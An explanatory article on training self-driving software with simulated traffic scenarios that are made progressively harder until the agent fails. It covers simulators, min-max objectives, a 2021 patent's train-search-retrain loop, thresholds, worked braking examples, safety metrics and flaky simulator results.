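# Training self-driving agents on scenarios made harder until they fail

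## Driving agents, simulators and the shortage of dangerous situations

Adversarial scenario training uses simulated traffic to teach self-driving software to handle danger. A program called the generator changes a traffic situation step by step, for example by making the rain heavier or having a pedestrian step out later, until the software fails. Engineers then train the software on that situation and repeat the process. The method draws on machine learning, robotics and software testing, which use different words for the same things, so a few terms need defining first.

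### What a driving agent does

The driving agent is the software that controls the car, which papers often call the ego vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international standard vocabulary for test scenarios, lists the software's possible inputs as cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), sonar, satellite positioning and detailed maps. The agent uses its inputs to set the steering, throttle and brakes many times a second.

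The policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. In most work on this subject, it is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Some agents are end-to-end, meaning that a single network maps "sensory inputs onto motor outputs", as *How to train a self-driving vehicle* puts it. Others are modular, with separate components that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and follow it. Many simulation experiments give the policy the positions and speeds of everything nearby, so they test the agent's decisions but not its ability to perceive its surroundings.

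### Scenarios, from type to exact numbers

ISO defines a scenario as a "sequence of scenes" that usually includes the automated car and its interactions as it drives. A scene is a snapshot of everything present at one moment. In ISO's example, a car is travelling at a set speed and a pedestrian is about to cross the street. The scenario begins when the pedestrian starts to cross. The car should slow down and stop until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

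Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed names for three levels of detail that much of the field has adopted. A functional scenario describes a type of situation in words, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, without specifying the distance between them or the pedestrian's speed. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, for instance a pedestrian who starts 10 to 50 metres ahead and walks at 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, say 22 metres and 1.4 metres per second. A simulator can run only concrete scenarios. From here on, "scenario" alone means a concrete scenario, and its "scenario parameters" are the numbers and categories that define it.

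ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the documentation for the widely used scenario format OpenSCENARIO, gives three ways to pick the values: in predefined steps, from a probability distribution, or at random. None of these depends on how the agent drove last time. A generator of the kind described above differs from ordinary scenario sampling because it uses that information.

### Running one scenario in a simulator

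A simulator is a program that computes what would happen on the road. Each run starts from a scene that specifies the map, the weather, and the position and speed of each road user. The simulator then repeats a cycle, perhaps ten or twenty times per simulated second. It computes what the car's sensors would register and passes this to the policy, which returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator applies these commands to a physical model of the car, moves the other road users forward by a fraction of a second, and checks for collisions. The run ends when the car reaches its destination, hits something or runs out of time. The record of the run provides the data for measures such as time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion.

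What a test result means depends heavily on how the other road users move. In log replay, they repeat movements recorded in real traffic, whatever the agent does. This takes little computation, and the movements are authentic. But if the agent brakes where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind will continue at its recorded speed and hit the agent's car. The simulator will then count a crash that a real driver would very likely have avoided. The alternative is traffic that reacts, where a model computes each road user's next movement from the current scene. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between scenarios that fix the whole course of events and scenarios that fix only the starting scene and let models play out the rest.

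The realism of reacting traffic depends on its model, which can be a simple formula for keeping a gap to the car in front or a network trained on recordings. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulation of the trained kind that came close to the real crash rate at a single roundabout, with 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres against 1.21 in reality.

Most of the experiments in later sections run on two simulators and one dataset. CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *CARLA*, with its own streets, buildings and vehicles and with adjustable sensors and weather. As *CARJAN* (2025) explains, a server simulates the physics and draws the images, while a separate Python program sets up the scenario and controls the road users during the run. A generator can therefore change a scenario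 by changing a few values in that program. CARLA's images make it suitable for agents that drive by camera, but drawing them makes it slow.

MetaDrive is a lighter, open-source simulator that assembles road maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, and can also load recorded traffic. Its speed suits reinforcement learning, which needs very many runs. The recordings often come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of more than 100,000 20-second segments of real American traffic, each with the tracks of the road users and a map of the street. Scenario generators often use such a recording as their base scenario.

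### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert. Engineers record what the expert observed and did, then adjust the network until its output in each recorded moment is close to the expert's action. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used recordings of a person driving through a CARLA town with a steering wheel and pedals. The driver stayed under 60 kilometres per hour and tried not to hit anyone, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A policy trained on these recordings has no examples of stopping at a red light, or of anything else the expert never did or met. Small errors also carry the car into positions the expert was never in, where the network has nothing to copy and its next error is likely to be larger.

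Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy drives, and at every step a formula written by the engineers gives it a small reward for progress along the route and a large negative reward for a collision. After a batch of runs, the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely, and the policy drives again. This requires no expert, but the policy crashes many times as it learns, so the training happens in simulation.

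The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to raise is the expected return. For a policy π and a scenario s it is

$$J(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and T is the last step of the run. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1, which makes later rewards count slightly less than early ones. 𝔼 is the average over many runs, which can differ even with the same policy and scenario because the policy, the sensors or the traffic may be partly random. If the reward is 1 per metre driven and −100 for a collision, and γ is 1, a run that covers all 100 metres of the route returns 100, and a run that ends in a collision after 60 metres returns −40. If half the runs complete the route and the other half end in that collision, J is 30.

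### Why ordinary driving teaches little about accidents

People rarely crash relative to the distance they drive, and fatal crashes are far rarer still. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If every mile carries a chance F of a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5 percent when n is 275 million, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

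Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse was 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, dismiss such company reports as biased because the cars mostly meet common, simple situations that they already know from training. That seems too harsh on Waymo's figures as a measure of its safety record, since they count public-road crashes regardless of fault and adjust the human benchmark for where the cars drive. But the objection does apply to learning, because Waymo's rates imply only about three of these serious crashes in 271 million miles, which is almost no data for training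 a network on them.

Liu and Feng (2024) state the problem mathematically in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. At each training step, the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, by averaging over a batch of samples. If only the dangerous samples carry information about how to avoid a crash, the ordinary samples cancel out on average, but they don't cancel exactly in any one batch, so they add noise. Under their assumptions, if one in 10^r samples is dangerous, dropping all the ordinary ones doesn't change the average gradient and cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 10^r, or at least a million when one sample in a million is dangerous.

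The assumptions are idealized. A policy learns something from ordinary miles, such as how to stay in its lane, so their contribution is not zero. Liu and Feng say that they chose the conditions to keep the theory simple. The result applies best to a policy that already drives competently and has only the rare cases left to learn.

The shortage therefore depends on how good the agent is. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated everyday traffic and gave it perfect knowledge of the objects around it. The planner still crashed about once every 240 miles, while an average human driver, according to the same paper, crashes about once every 540,000 miles. If an agent crashes as often as this planner did, engineers can find plenty of its failures simply by letting it drive. An agent as safe as an average human driver will rarely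 fail, and, as Liu and Feng point out, each improvement makes the remaining failures harder to find.

Counting near misses as well as crashes eases the shortage of dangerous situations. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, a news article from July 2026, Liu says near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. Even so, they are a small part of a good driver's day. The other remedy is to create dangerous situations in a simulator, which can put a child behind a parked van as often as needed without hurting anyone.

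### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training seeks the policy with the highest average J over scenarios drawn from P, the distribution of scenarios as they occur in traffic. A policy can have a high average and still fail disastrously in a rare scenario. For example, one policy might return 100 in all but one of a million scenarios, and in that one hit a pedestrian and return −100. A more careful policy might return 99 in all of them. The first policy's average is higher by almost a full point.

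Adversarial scenario training starts from a different objective, which judges each policy by the scenario it handles worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{s \in S} \; J(\pi, s)$$

The inner part of the expression is the lowest expected return that a given policy gets in any scenario s in the permitted set S. The best policy is the one for which this lowest value is highest. By this standard the careful policy is better, since its lowest expected return is 99 and the other policy's is −100. Researchers usually call this a min-max objective because, with losses instead of rewards, the goal is to minimise the maximum loss.

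Each scenario in S needs to be solvable, meaning that at least one possible policy could drive through it safely. If S includes a scenario where a lorry appears one metre in front of a car at full speed, every policy crashes there. The minimum is then about equally bad for all policies, and the objective can't be used to distinguish good drivers from poor ones.

The objective also takes no account of how likely a scenario is. A once-in-a-century event counts as much as a busy rush-hour junction, and a policy trained strictly for the worst case may end up driving very slowly everywhere. For testing, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a safety measure, such as the smallest time to collision, falls below a threshold in normal traffic, instead of requiring safety in every scenario. This probability is arguably more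 useful for deciding whether a car is fit for the road, but it does not by itself give a policy scenarios to train on.

Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly either. Ten scenario parameters with ten possible values each make ten billion concrete scenarios. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than 300 years to try them all, and by then the policy would have changed many times. Instead, the generator tries a few scenarios and uses the agent's result on each to choose what to change next.

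## The basic loop: train, make harder, stop at failure, retrain

*Iterative generation of adversarial scenarios* (Shkurti, Dudek and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that combines this kind of search with training. It is US patent 11,036,232, which was granted in June 2021 after a provisional application in September 2018.

The inventors saw two existing ways to get test scenarios. Engineers could write them by hand and rank them by apparent difficulty, from a quiet motorway in sunshine to a crowded city street in rain. Or a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples resembling its training data, could make them in bulk. Neither method is tailored to the particular agent. The software may easily handle a street that seems hard to a person, yet may fail on an empty road with the sun low in front of the camera.

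### One pass through the loop

The loop needs a simulator, an agent that can learn, and a library of scenarios. The library starts with one or more base scenarios. These can come from a car that recorded camera images, lidar measurements and road layouts as it drove, or from a simulation. The agent may already have had some training. In outline, the loop runs like this:

```
library = base scenarios

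repeat
    repeat
        sample = scenarios drawn from library
        train the policy on sample
    until performance on sample >= mastery threshold

    if the agent has mastered enough hard scenarios, stop

    scenario = a scenario from library
    repeat
        scenario = change(scenario, earlier results)
        result = performance in scenario
    until result < failure threshold

    add scenario to library
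```

The first inner block is ordinary training. The program draws scenarios from the library, trains the policy on them and measures the agent's performance. It repeats these steps until the agent reaches the mastery threshold, the performance required before the generator makes any scenario harder.

The second inner block is the search, during which the policy stays fixed. The generator changes one or more scenario parameters, and the simulator runs the agent through the new version. If the agent passes, the generator discards that version as too easy and makes another change. The search ends when the agent's performance on a version drops below the failure threshold. The generator stores that version in the library as a hard scenario, and training resumes with it available for sampling.

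A discarded version doesn't enter the library, but its result still helps the generator choose the next change. In the pseudocode, each change starts from the latest version, so small changes add up. The discarded versions include near misses, which might have been useful for training.

The inventors don't specify how many hard scenarios are "enough". The loop they outline also has no way to stop if the agent passes every version within the permitted limits, so a working program would need to cap the number of attempts.

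The patent uses "training" broadly. For a neural network, it means adjusting the weights. For an agent that follows hand-written rules, it can mean that a programmer edits the rules until the agent copes. Engineers can also train only the part of a modular agent that chooses actions.

The patent's abstract covers more methods than the outline above. It includes the step-by-step changes, the failure threshold and the retraining, but not the mastery threshold, which comes from the detailed version of the method. A system could skip the first inner block, start searching with whatever agent it has, and still fit the abstract. Without a mastery threshold, though, the generator may start making scenarios harder while the agent still fails the easy ones.

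### What the generator can change

The inventors divide the scenario parameters into two groups. The environment group covers road layout, barriers, signs, traffic lights, road surface condition, lighting and weather. The other group covers the behaviour of other road users, including cyclists, pedestrians and animals. The generator can set the behaviour of each road user separately, and a road user it controls this way is called an adversary.

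The two groups test different parts of the agent. Fog makes it harder to detect a pedestrian, while a car that cuts in sharply makes it harder to plan a safe path. Which changes matter depends on what the agent receives as input. If the simulator gives the agent the exact position of everything nearby, darkness has no effect, but a wet road still lengthens the braking distance.

Behaviour is harder to express as numbers. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, reviewed 32 works and found three degrees of control over other road users. In the first, the generator sets only where they start and how fast they move. In the second, it adds a trigger, such as having a pedestrian start walking when the car comes within a certain distance. In the third, it controls their movement at every step of the simulation.

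Finer control allows more kinds of dangerous movement but makes the search larger. A pedestrian with a fixed starting point and a fixed speed needs only a few parameters. If the generator could choose a new speed ten times a second for ten seconds, the speed alone would need a hundred parameters. A common compromise is to give the adversary a small policy, a formula that turns the current situation into the adversary's next movement. The generator then changes only the numbers in that formula.

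The patent lists many more parameters than researchers had tried by the end of 2021. Most of the papers in the survey changed how other vehicles moved. Only one changed the position of traffic signs, and none included temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites. Zhong and colleagues think such changes are very likely to cause failures, because the road may no longer match the detailed map the car relies on.

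### Two thresholds

The mastery threshold applies to a sample of scenarios and decides when training may stop. The failure threshold applies to a single new scenario and decides when the search may stop. The inventors allow the two to differ. Suppose the program measures both by the return. The policy π then has to satisfy the first condition below to leave training, and a new scenario s′ has to satisfy the second to end the search:

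$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, s_i) \ge m \qquad\qquad J(\pi, s') < k$$

Here s₁ to sₙ are the sampled scenarios, m is the mastery threshold and k is the failure threshold. Averaging over the sample is only one possible choice, and it can hide a failure in a single scenario. With the earlier reward of 1 per metre and −100 for a collision, on routes of 100 metres, an agent that completes 19 of 20 scenarios but crashes after 60 metres in the last has an average reward of 93. If m is 90, training ends even though the agent still crashes in the scenario that the generator has just added.

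The inventors' sampling options reduce this problem. The program can weight scenarios by the agent's performance, so that an agent that does badly in rain gets more rainy scenarios, from drizzle to downpour. A stricter rule would require the agent to pass every sampled scenario, but then a single scenario that no policy could survive would keep the loop in training forever.

A wide gap between the two thresholds can also keep useful scenarios out of training. Suppose m is 90 and k is 0, and in a new scenario the agent stops after 60 metres and never moves again. Its score of 60 is below the mastery threshold but above the failure threshold, so the generator discards the scenario and the agent never practises it. With k at 90, the score would count as a failure and the generator would keep the scenario. If k were higher than m, however, the same score could count as both mastery and failure,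 and the search might end on a version almost identical to one in the last training sample.

If the mastery test uses exactly the scenarios the agent trained on, the agent can pass by memorising, for example, that the pedestrian always appears at the third parked car. The inventors suggest setting some scenarios aside for evaluation, or adding small random variations to the training scenarios before the test.

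### Choosing a change

The patent lists many ways to choose the next change and doesn't favour any of them. The simplest is to raise or lower a numeric parameter by a fixed amount each time. The generator can also estimate how much the agent's performance changes when a parameter changes slightly (the gradient), then move the parameter in the direction that lowers performance. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which untried values are the most promising. Categories have no natural order, so a programmer can write a rule such as "rain is harder than sunshine". Another option is to make other road users behave in ways that leave the policy less certain about what to do.

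These options use the agent's results very differently. With fixed steps, the generator checks only whether the agent passed, and keeps going if it did. With a gradient or Bayesian optimisation, the size of each result affects where the generator looks next. Shkurti and colleagues also list random sampling, which ignores earlier results unless the generator uses them to narrow the range it samples from. Since they require every change to depend on the agent's earlier performance, purely random sampling does not really fit their own description.

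Whichever option it uses, the generator must stay within limits that keep the scenario realistic. The inventors would rule out, for example, a motorway on which all the cars drive backwards at high speed.

In this loop, the generator changes the scenario only after a run ends. Testing usually works this way too. Of the 32 works that Zhong and colleagues reviewed, 24 adapt their scenarios between runs, five use only scenarios chosen in advance, and three use reinforcement learning to train adversaries that react to the agent at every step of the simulation.

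### A worked example

Suppose a car is driving past parked vans at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour. A pedestrian steps out and stands in its path. The distance d that the car needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes act and a is the rate at which it then slows down. The agent's first policy takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 5 metres before it starts to brake and another 8.3 metres while braking, so it needs 13.3 metres in all.

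The generator changes only one scenario parameter, the distance between the car and the pedestrian when the pedestrian steps out. In the base scenario this is 30 metres, and the car stops with almost 17 metres to spare. The generator then moves the pedestrian 4 metres nearer each time, to 26, 22, 18 and 14 metres. At 14 metres the car stops 0.7 metres short of the pedestrian, which is a pass because only a collision counts as failure in this example. At 10 metres the car has only 5 metres in which to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at 6.3 metres per second, about 23 kilometres per hour. The search ends, and the 10-metre version goes into the library.

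Suppose retraining teaches the policy to react in 0.2 seconds and to brake at 8 m/s². The car now stops in 8.25 metres, so it passes the 10-metre version. The generator starts again from 10 metres, now in steps of 1 metre. The agent passes at 9 metres and fails at 8, where it hits the pedestrian at 2 m/s.

If 0.2 seconds is the fastest the sensors and computer can respond, and 8 m/s² is the most the tyres can deliver, training can't help the car avoid that last collision by braking. Driving slightly slower beforehand would avoid it, since from 9.8 metres per second the car stops in just under 8 metres. But the agent can do this only if the scenario starts early enough for it to slow down before the pedestrian steps out.

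The environment can also shift the limit. If the generator adds rain that reduces the braking limit to 5 m/s², the shortest possible stopping distance rises to 12 metres. The agent has just learned to pass the 10-metre version on a dry road, but in that rain it can't brake in time to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Two changes that are harmless separately can therefore make a scenario impossible when combined, and testing one parameter at a time would not reveal this.

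### How large a step to take

The versions worth training on are those that the current policy fails but a better policy could pass. For the first policy in the example, they lie between 8.25 and 13.3 metres. This range is about 5 metres wide, so a generator moving in 4-metre steps can't skip it. With 8-metre steps, the generator would go from 30 metres to 22, 14 and then 6. It would skip every version from which the agent could have learned to brake better, record a failure at 6 metres, and store a scenario in which braking can't help.

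The useful range shrinks as the agent improves, so a step size that works early in training can be too large later. Suppose the first round of retraining had only brought the policy to a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7.5 m/s². The car would then stop in 9.7 metres and pass with the pedestrian at 10. Another step of 4 metres would put the pedestrian at 6 metres, again too close for braking to prevent a collision. The generator would have skipped all the useful versions, which would now lie between 8.25 and 9.7 metres.

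Small steps avoid this but take many runs. If the generator moved the pedestrian 25 centimetres at a time, it would need 67 changes to get from 30 metres to the first policy's first failure, at 13.25 metres. The generator can find the boundary much faster by taking large steps until the agent fails, then repeatedly halving the interval between the last pass and the failure. The first policy passes at 14 metres and fails at 10, so the generator tries 12. The policy fails there and at 13, passes at 13.5 and fails at 13.25. Five large steps and four halvings locate the boundary to within the same 25 centimetres, using nine changes instead of 67, and each further halving doubles the precision.

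Tang, Zhou and colleagues used this kind of search in 2021 to test Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. According to Zhong and colleagues, the program picked representative routes from a map, then used repeated halving to find parameters for the other vehicles on each route that brought them as close as possible to Apollo's car.

Halving assumes that there is only one boundary, with passes on one side and failures on the other. This holds for a pedestrian who is instantly in the car's path, but may not for one who has to walk there from the kerb. If the walking pedestrian sets off early, the car has time to stop. If they set off very late, the car has already gone by. The collisions happen at start times in between, so a generator that tries one early and one late start gets two passes and may report that there are no failures.

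Any failure ends the search in the patent's loop, so the generator doesn't have to locate the boundary. But which failure it finds affects what the agent has to learn. The first policy needs to stop only 8 centimetres sooner at 13.25 metres, but 3.3 metres sooner at 10 metres, which takes a much larger change in how it drives.

### Why the search stops at the first failure

Stopping at the first failure is unusual in testing. Only four of the 32 works in the survey aimed to find a first failing scenario in as few runs as possible. Most of the others aimed to find as many failures as possible, and a few looked for the single worst case. A tester treats the software as a finished product, so every further failure is another fault to report.

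In training, a long list of failures quickly goes out of date, because the policy changes after each search. In the example, retraining on the 10-metre version also fixed every other failure between 8.25 and 13.3 metres. If the generator had first collected a hundred failures from that range, it would have spent most of its runs on failures that one round of training would fix.

The drawback is that each search follows a single path from a single starting point. If the agent keeps failing because of pedestrians, the generator may never add fog. Starting each search from a different scenario in the library helps, as does changing a different parameter each time, but the patent prescribes neither.

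The min-max objective requires the scenario with the lowest return, but a search that stops early accepts any scenario where J(π, s) is below k. Stopping early therefore takes far fewer runs. It probably also yields more solvable scenarios, since the worst scenario in a large set is often one that no driver could handle. But the policy only learns to handle the failures that the generator happened to find, so the loop doesn't guarantee anything about its worst case.

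The length of the search is a rough measure of progress. Zhong and colleagues note that the sooner a search finds a failure, the easier it usually is to make that system fail. If the generator needed five changes to make the first policy fail and fifty for a later one, the agent has probably improved. Zhong and colleagues also warn that a search method may suit one system better than another, so these counts are a poor way to compare different agents. Even for one agent, the count may rise only because the policy has adapted to this particular generator.

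### From the patent to an experiment

The patent describes the method but contains no measurements. The examiner had to decide whether the loop was new and not obvious, not whether it makes cars safer. The closest source of evidence on safety is an experiment that three of the five inventors, Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek, presented in 2019 at ICRA, a major robotics conference, as *Generating adversarial driving scenarios in high-fidelity simulators*.

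Zhong and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. Their agent, a lane follower with a front camera, had learned by imitation. It could stay in its lane, keep its distance from the car ahead and brake in an emergency. They used the generator to test it in an unprotected right turn, where the driver has no green arrow and must judge when the way is clear.

One other vehicle and one pedestrian acted as adversaries. A control policy set their position and speed at each step. The generator used Bayesian optimisation to change that policy between runs, so as to reduce the smallest distance between the agent's car and the adversaries. Zhong and colleagues list the work among the four that searched for a first failure.

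The experiment combines step-by-step changes, a search for failure and retraining. For the retraining, the researchers then added the generated scenarios to the agent's training set and fine-tuned the policy, continuing its training from the existing weights. Because the agent learned by imitation, an expert also had to demonstrate how to drive the scenarios it had failed. The researchers report that the agent drove more safely afterwards.

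This result is encouraging, but it covers only one research agent facing two adversaries. Zhong and colleagues likewise complain that many methods in the field have been shown to work only on one or two systems below commercial standard. The project page for this work, *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, presents simulated scenarios only as a "preliminary assessment" of driving software, to be used alongside records of how far cars travel on real roads before a human has to intervene.

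Two of the other inventors later worked on a different way to find hard situations, described in *Method and system for training reinforcement learning agent using adversarial sampling* (Amirloo Abolfathi, Luo and Yadmellat, 2024), a patent owned by the Chinese technology company Huawei. As in the earlier method, the agent must reach a set goal before moving on to harder situations, and it first trains on evenly drawn samples. A second model then learns from records of the agent's driving to predict how likely it is to fail in a given sequence of situations, and the program uses these predictions to select what the agent trains on next. The method retrains the agent, but it doesn't change scenario parameters step by step or continue a search until the agent fails. It could save many runs if the predictions are good, but if they are wrong about some type of situation, the agent may get little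 practice where it needs it.

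## Measuring performance and deciding that the agent has failed

The mastery and failure thresholds are both numbers, so engineers need to score each run numerically. The measure they choose affects which failures the generator finds.

### What to measure in a run

Li and colleagues divide the usual measures into three levels. Safety measures include the crash rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent's car collides. Functional measures include route completion, the share of the planned route that the agent drives before the episode ends. Etiquette measures, such as average acceleration, describe how smoothly the agent drives. A crash rate means little without route completion, because a car that never sets off will rarely crash.

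Simulators can also count broken traffic rules. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, lists the checks in CARLA's Leaderboard, a public benchmark for driving agents. The checks include collisions, running red lights and stop signs, leaving the lane, blocking other vehicles, failing to yield to an ambulance and driving much more slowly than the traffic. The paper's MetaDrive tests, which had no pedestrians or stop signs, could check only for collisions with vehicles or the pavement, leaving the lane and running out of time.

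Two other measures show how close a run came to a collision. One is the smallest distance between the agent's car and anything else. The other is the smallest time to collision. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

Distance and time to collision can both misrepresent danger. Distance is small whenever the car waits in a queue at a red light, which is harmless. Time to collision stays high in the queue, but it also stays high when two cars drive side by side at the same speed, however narrow the gap. The results also depend on how time to collision is calculated. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues measured it from the centre of the agent's car and ended the run at impact. A car is longer than it is wide, so a sideswipe brings the other vehicle nearer to that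 centre than a front or rear collision does. Sideswipes therefore got the lowest values, and the search produced many of them.

### Combining the measures

The simplest way to get one score is a weighted sum. With invented weights, it could look like this:

$$R = 100\,c - 60\,x - 10\,v - 5\,b$$

Here c is the share of the route completed, x is 1 if the car collided and 0 otherwise, v is the number of rule violations, and b is the number of times the car braked hard.

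An agent that finishes the route but clips a parked car scores 40, the same as an agent that stops for good after 40 percent of the route. If the failure threshold k is 50, both fail, though the first needs to learn to steer and the second to keep going. If k is 30, both pass, even though the first hit a car. Every collision counts as a failure only if the collision penalty is larger than 100 − k.

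Small faults can also add up to a failure. An agent that finishes the route safely but brakes hard eleven times scores 45, which is a failure at k = 50. A generator could then fill the library with scenarios that make the ride uncomfortable rather than dangerous. The easiest remedy is to record collisions separately and treat any collision as a failure, whatever the total score.

Temporal logic offers a way to combine rules without trading one fault against another. It is a formal language for rules about how a run unfolds, such as "the distance to the car ahead is always more than d_safe". Each rule has a robustness value, which for this one is

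$$\rho = \min_t \left( d(t) - d_{\text{safe}} \right)$$

where d(t) is the distance at time t. If the safe distance is 2 metres and the cars never come closer than 5, the robustness is 3. If they come within half a metre, it is −1.5. The sign shows whether the agent kept the rule, and the size shows by how much. Two rules joined by "and" get the smaller of their two values, so a smooth ride can't make up for a collision. Engineers do have to put the values on a common scale first, because half a metre of distance and half a metre per second of speed are not comparable.

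The meaning of the sign depends on whether the rule is written for the driving system or for its attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) wrote the rule for an attacking car, which succeeds if two of the other cars come too close to each other at some point while it stays safe. A positive value therefore means that the driving system under attack has failed. The attacker learns by reinforcement and steers at every step of a run. They collected failures over a fixed number of samples and didn't retrain the driving system.

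### Why a search needs more than pass or fail

In the earlier example with the parked vans, the agent passed with the pedestrian at 30, 26, 22, 18 and 14 metres. A generator that records only collisions gets the same result from all five runs. If it instead records the distance left when the car stops, it gets 16.7, 12.7, 8.7, 4.7 and 0.7 metres, and after two runs it could predict that the agent will fail at about 13.3 metres.

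That generator had only one parameter to change, and its programmer knew which direction was harder. Graded scores matter much more with ten parameters. Suppose the generator moves the pedestrian 4 metres nearer and the margin shrinks by 4 metres, then repaints the vans and the margin stays the same. It can use these scores to select further changes to the pedestrian's position. With only pass-or-fail results, both changes would count as passes, and the generator would have to guess until something crashed.

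The agent counts as having failed once its graded score crosses a threshold. This can happen without a collision. For example, a generator could stop when the time to collision falls below one second and store the near miss.

The distance between cars is zero in every crash, so it can't be used to compare crashes. Impact speed can rank them by severity. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) ranks crashes by how hard they were to avoid. For each crash, it counts the safe paths that had been open to the car and works out how long before impact the car had to act.

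### When to stop searching

The patent's loop stops at the first score below the failure threshold, so that training can resume quickly. The search can instead run for a fixed time and keep the worst cases. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes MultiSim, which searches for roads on which a lane-keeping system strays more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre. It changes the angles and lengths of road segments step by step and recombines the roads that gave the system most trouble. It continues for up to six hours and doesn't retrain the system. In tests of MultiSim and its rivals, the average time to the first failure later confirmed by rerunning ranged from 22 to 80 percent of the search time, depending on the method, the simulators and the lane-keeping system.

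The remaining time can yield more varied and more severe failures. These are more useful for testing, where the goal is a full list of faults, than for a training loop that is about to change the policy.

Another option is to look for the most likely failure, as adaptive stress testing does (the next section explains how). *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for this, citing a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. If a generator finds only driving failures that are just as rare, training on them will take up time without making the agent noticeably safer.

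Zhao and colleagues also compare searching with simply driving, using a model in which the agent has a single fault. The fault causes a failure in a share q of everyday scenarios, and engineers repair it perfectly once they have seen it. After t tests, the expected share of failures that remains is

$$q\,(1-q)^t \;\text{ with everyday scenarios,} \qquad q\,(1-d)^t \;\text{ with a search,}$$

where d is the chance that a scenario from the search triggers the fault. If q is 1 in 1,000 and t is 1,000, everyday driving leaves 37 percent of the original risk. A search with d at 1 in 100 leaves 0.004 percent.

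But d isn't always larger than q. Suppose a search divides 1,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and the fault occurs in only one type, which makes up a fifth of all traffic. The search tests that type 10 times, while 1,000 tests drawn from everyday driving would include it about 200 times. The model can also overstate the benefit of repairs, since retraining a network may fix a fault only partly or introduce a new one.

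A generator can also aim for a band of success rates, such as scenarios the agent passes between 30 and 70 percent of the time. This suits reinforcement learning, which compares actions that turned out better than expected with actions that turned out worse. A scenario that the agent always fails in the same way offers little to compare. However, checking that a scenario falls within the band takes many runs. If the agent passes five runs out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is 19 to 81 percent, which is wider than the band. Some methods therefore predict the success rate without simulating the scenario, as a later section describes.

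### Failures that happen by chance

The same scenario can end differently each time it is run. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times with TransFuser++, an agent that drives by camera and lidar. In 96 scenarios (43.6 percent), the number of violations of at least one type differed between runs. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes overtook the agent and cut in, causing a severe collision, and sometimes changed lanes while still behind the agent, causing a milder one. Runs of nearly all the scenarios began to diverge within the first few steps, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets scenarios up. In MetaDrive, with a different agent, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied.

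A varying count doesn't always turn a pass into a failure. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often the verdict itself changed in five combinations of simulator and driving system. They ran each test ten times. On whichever measure changed most often, between 1 and 74 percent of tests passed in some runs and failed in others, depending on the combination. They also watched videos of 40 tests with varying scores, and only one broke the laws of physics (the streets disappeared). The rest showed unstable control or ordinary small differences in driving, so simulator glitches are not a good reason to discard such tests.

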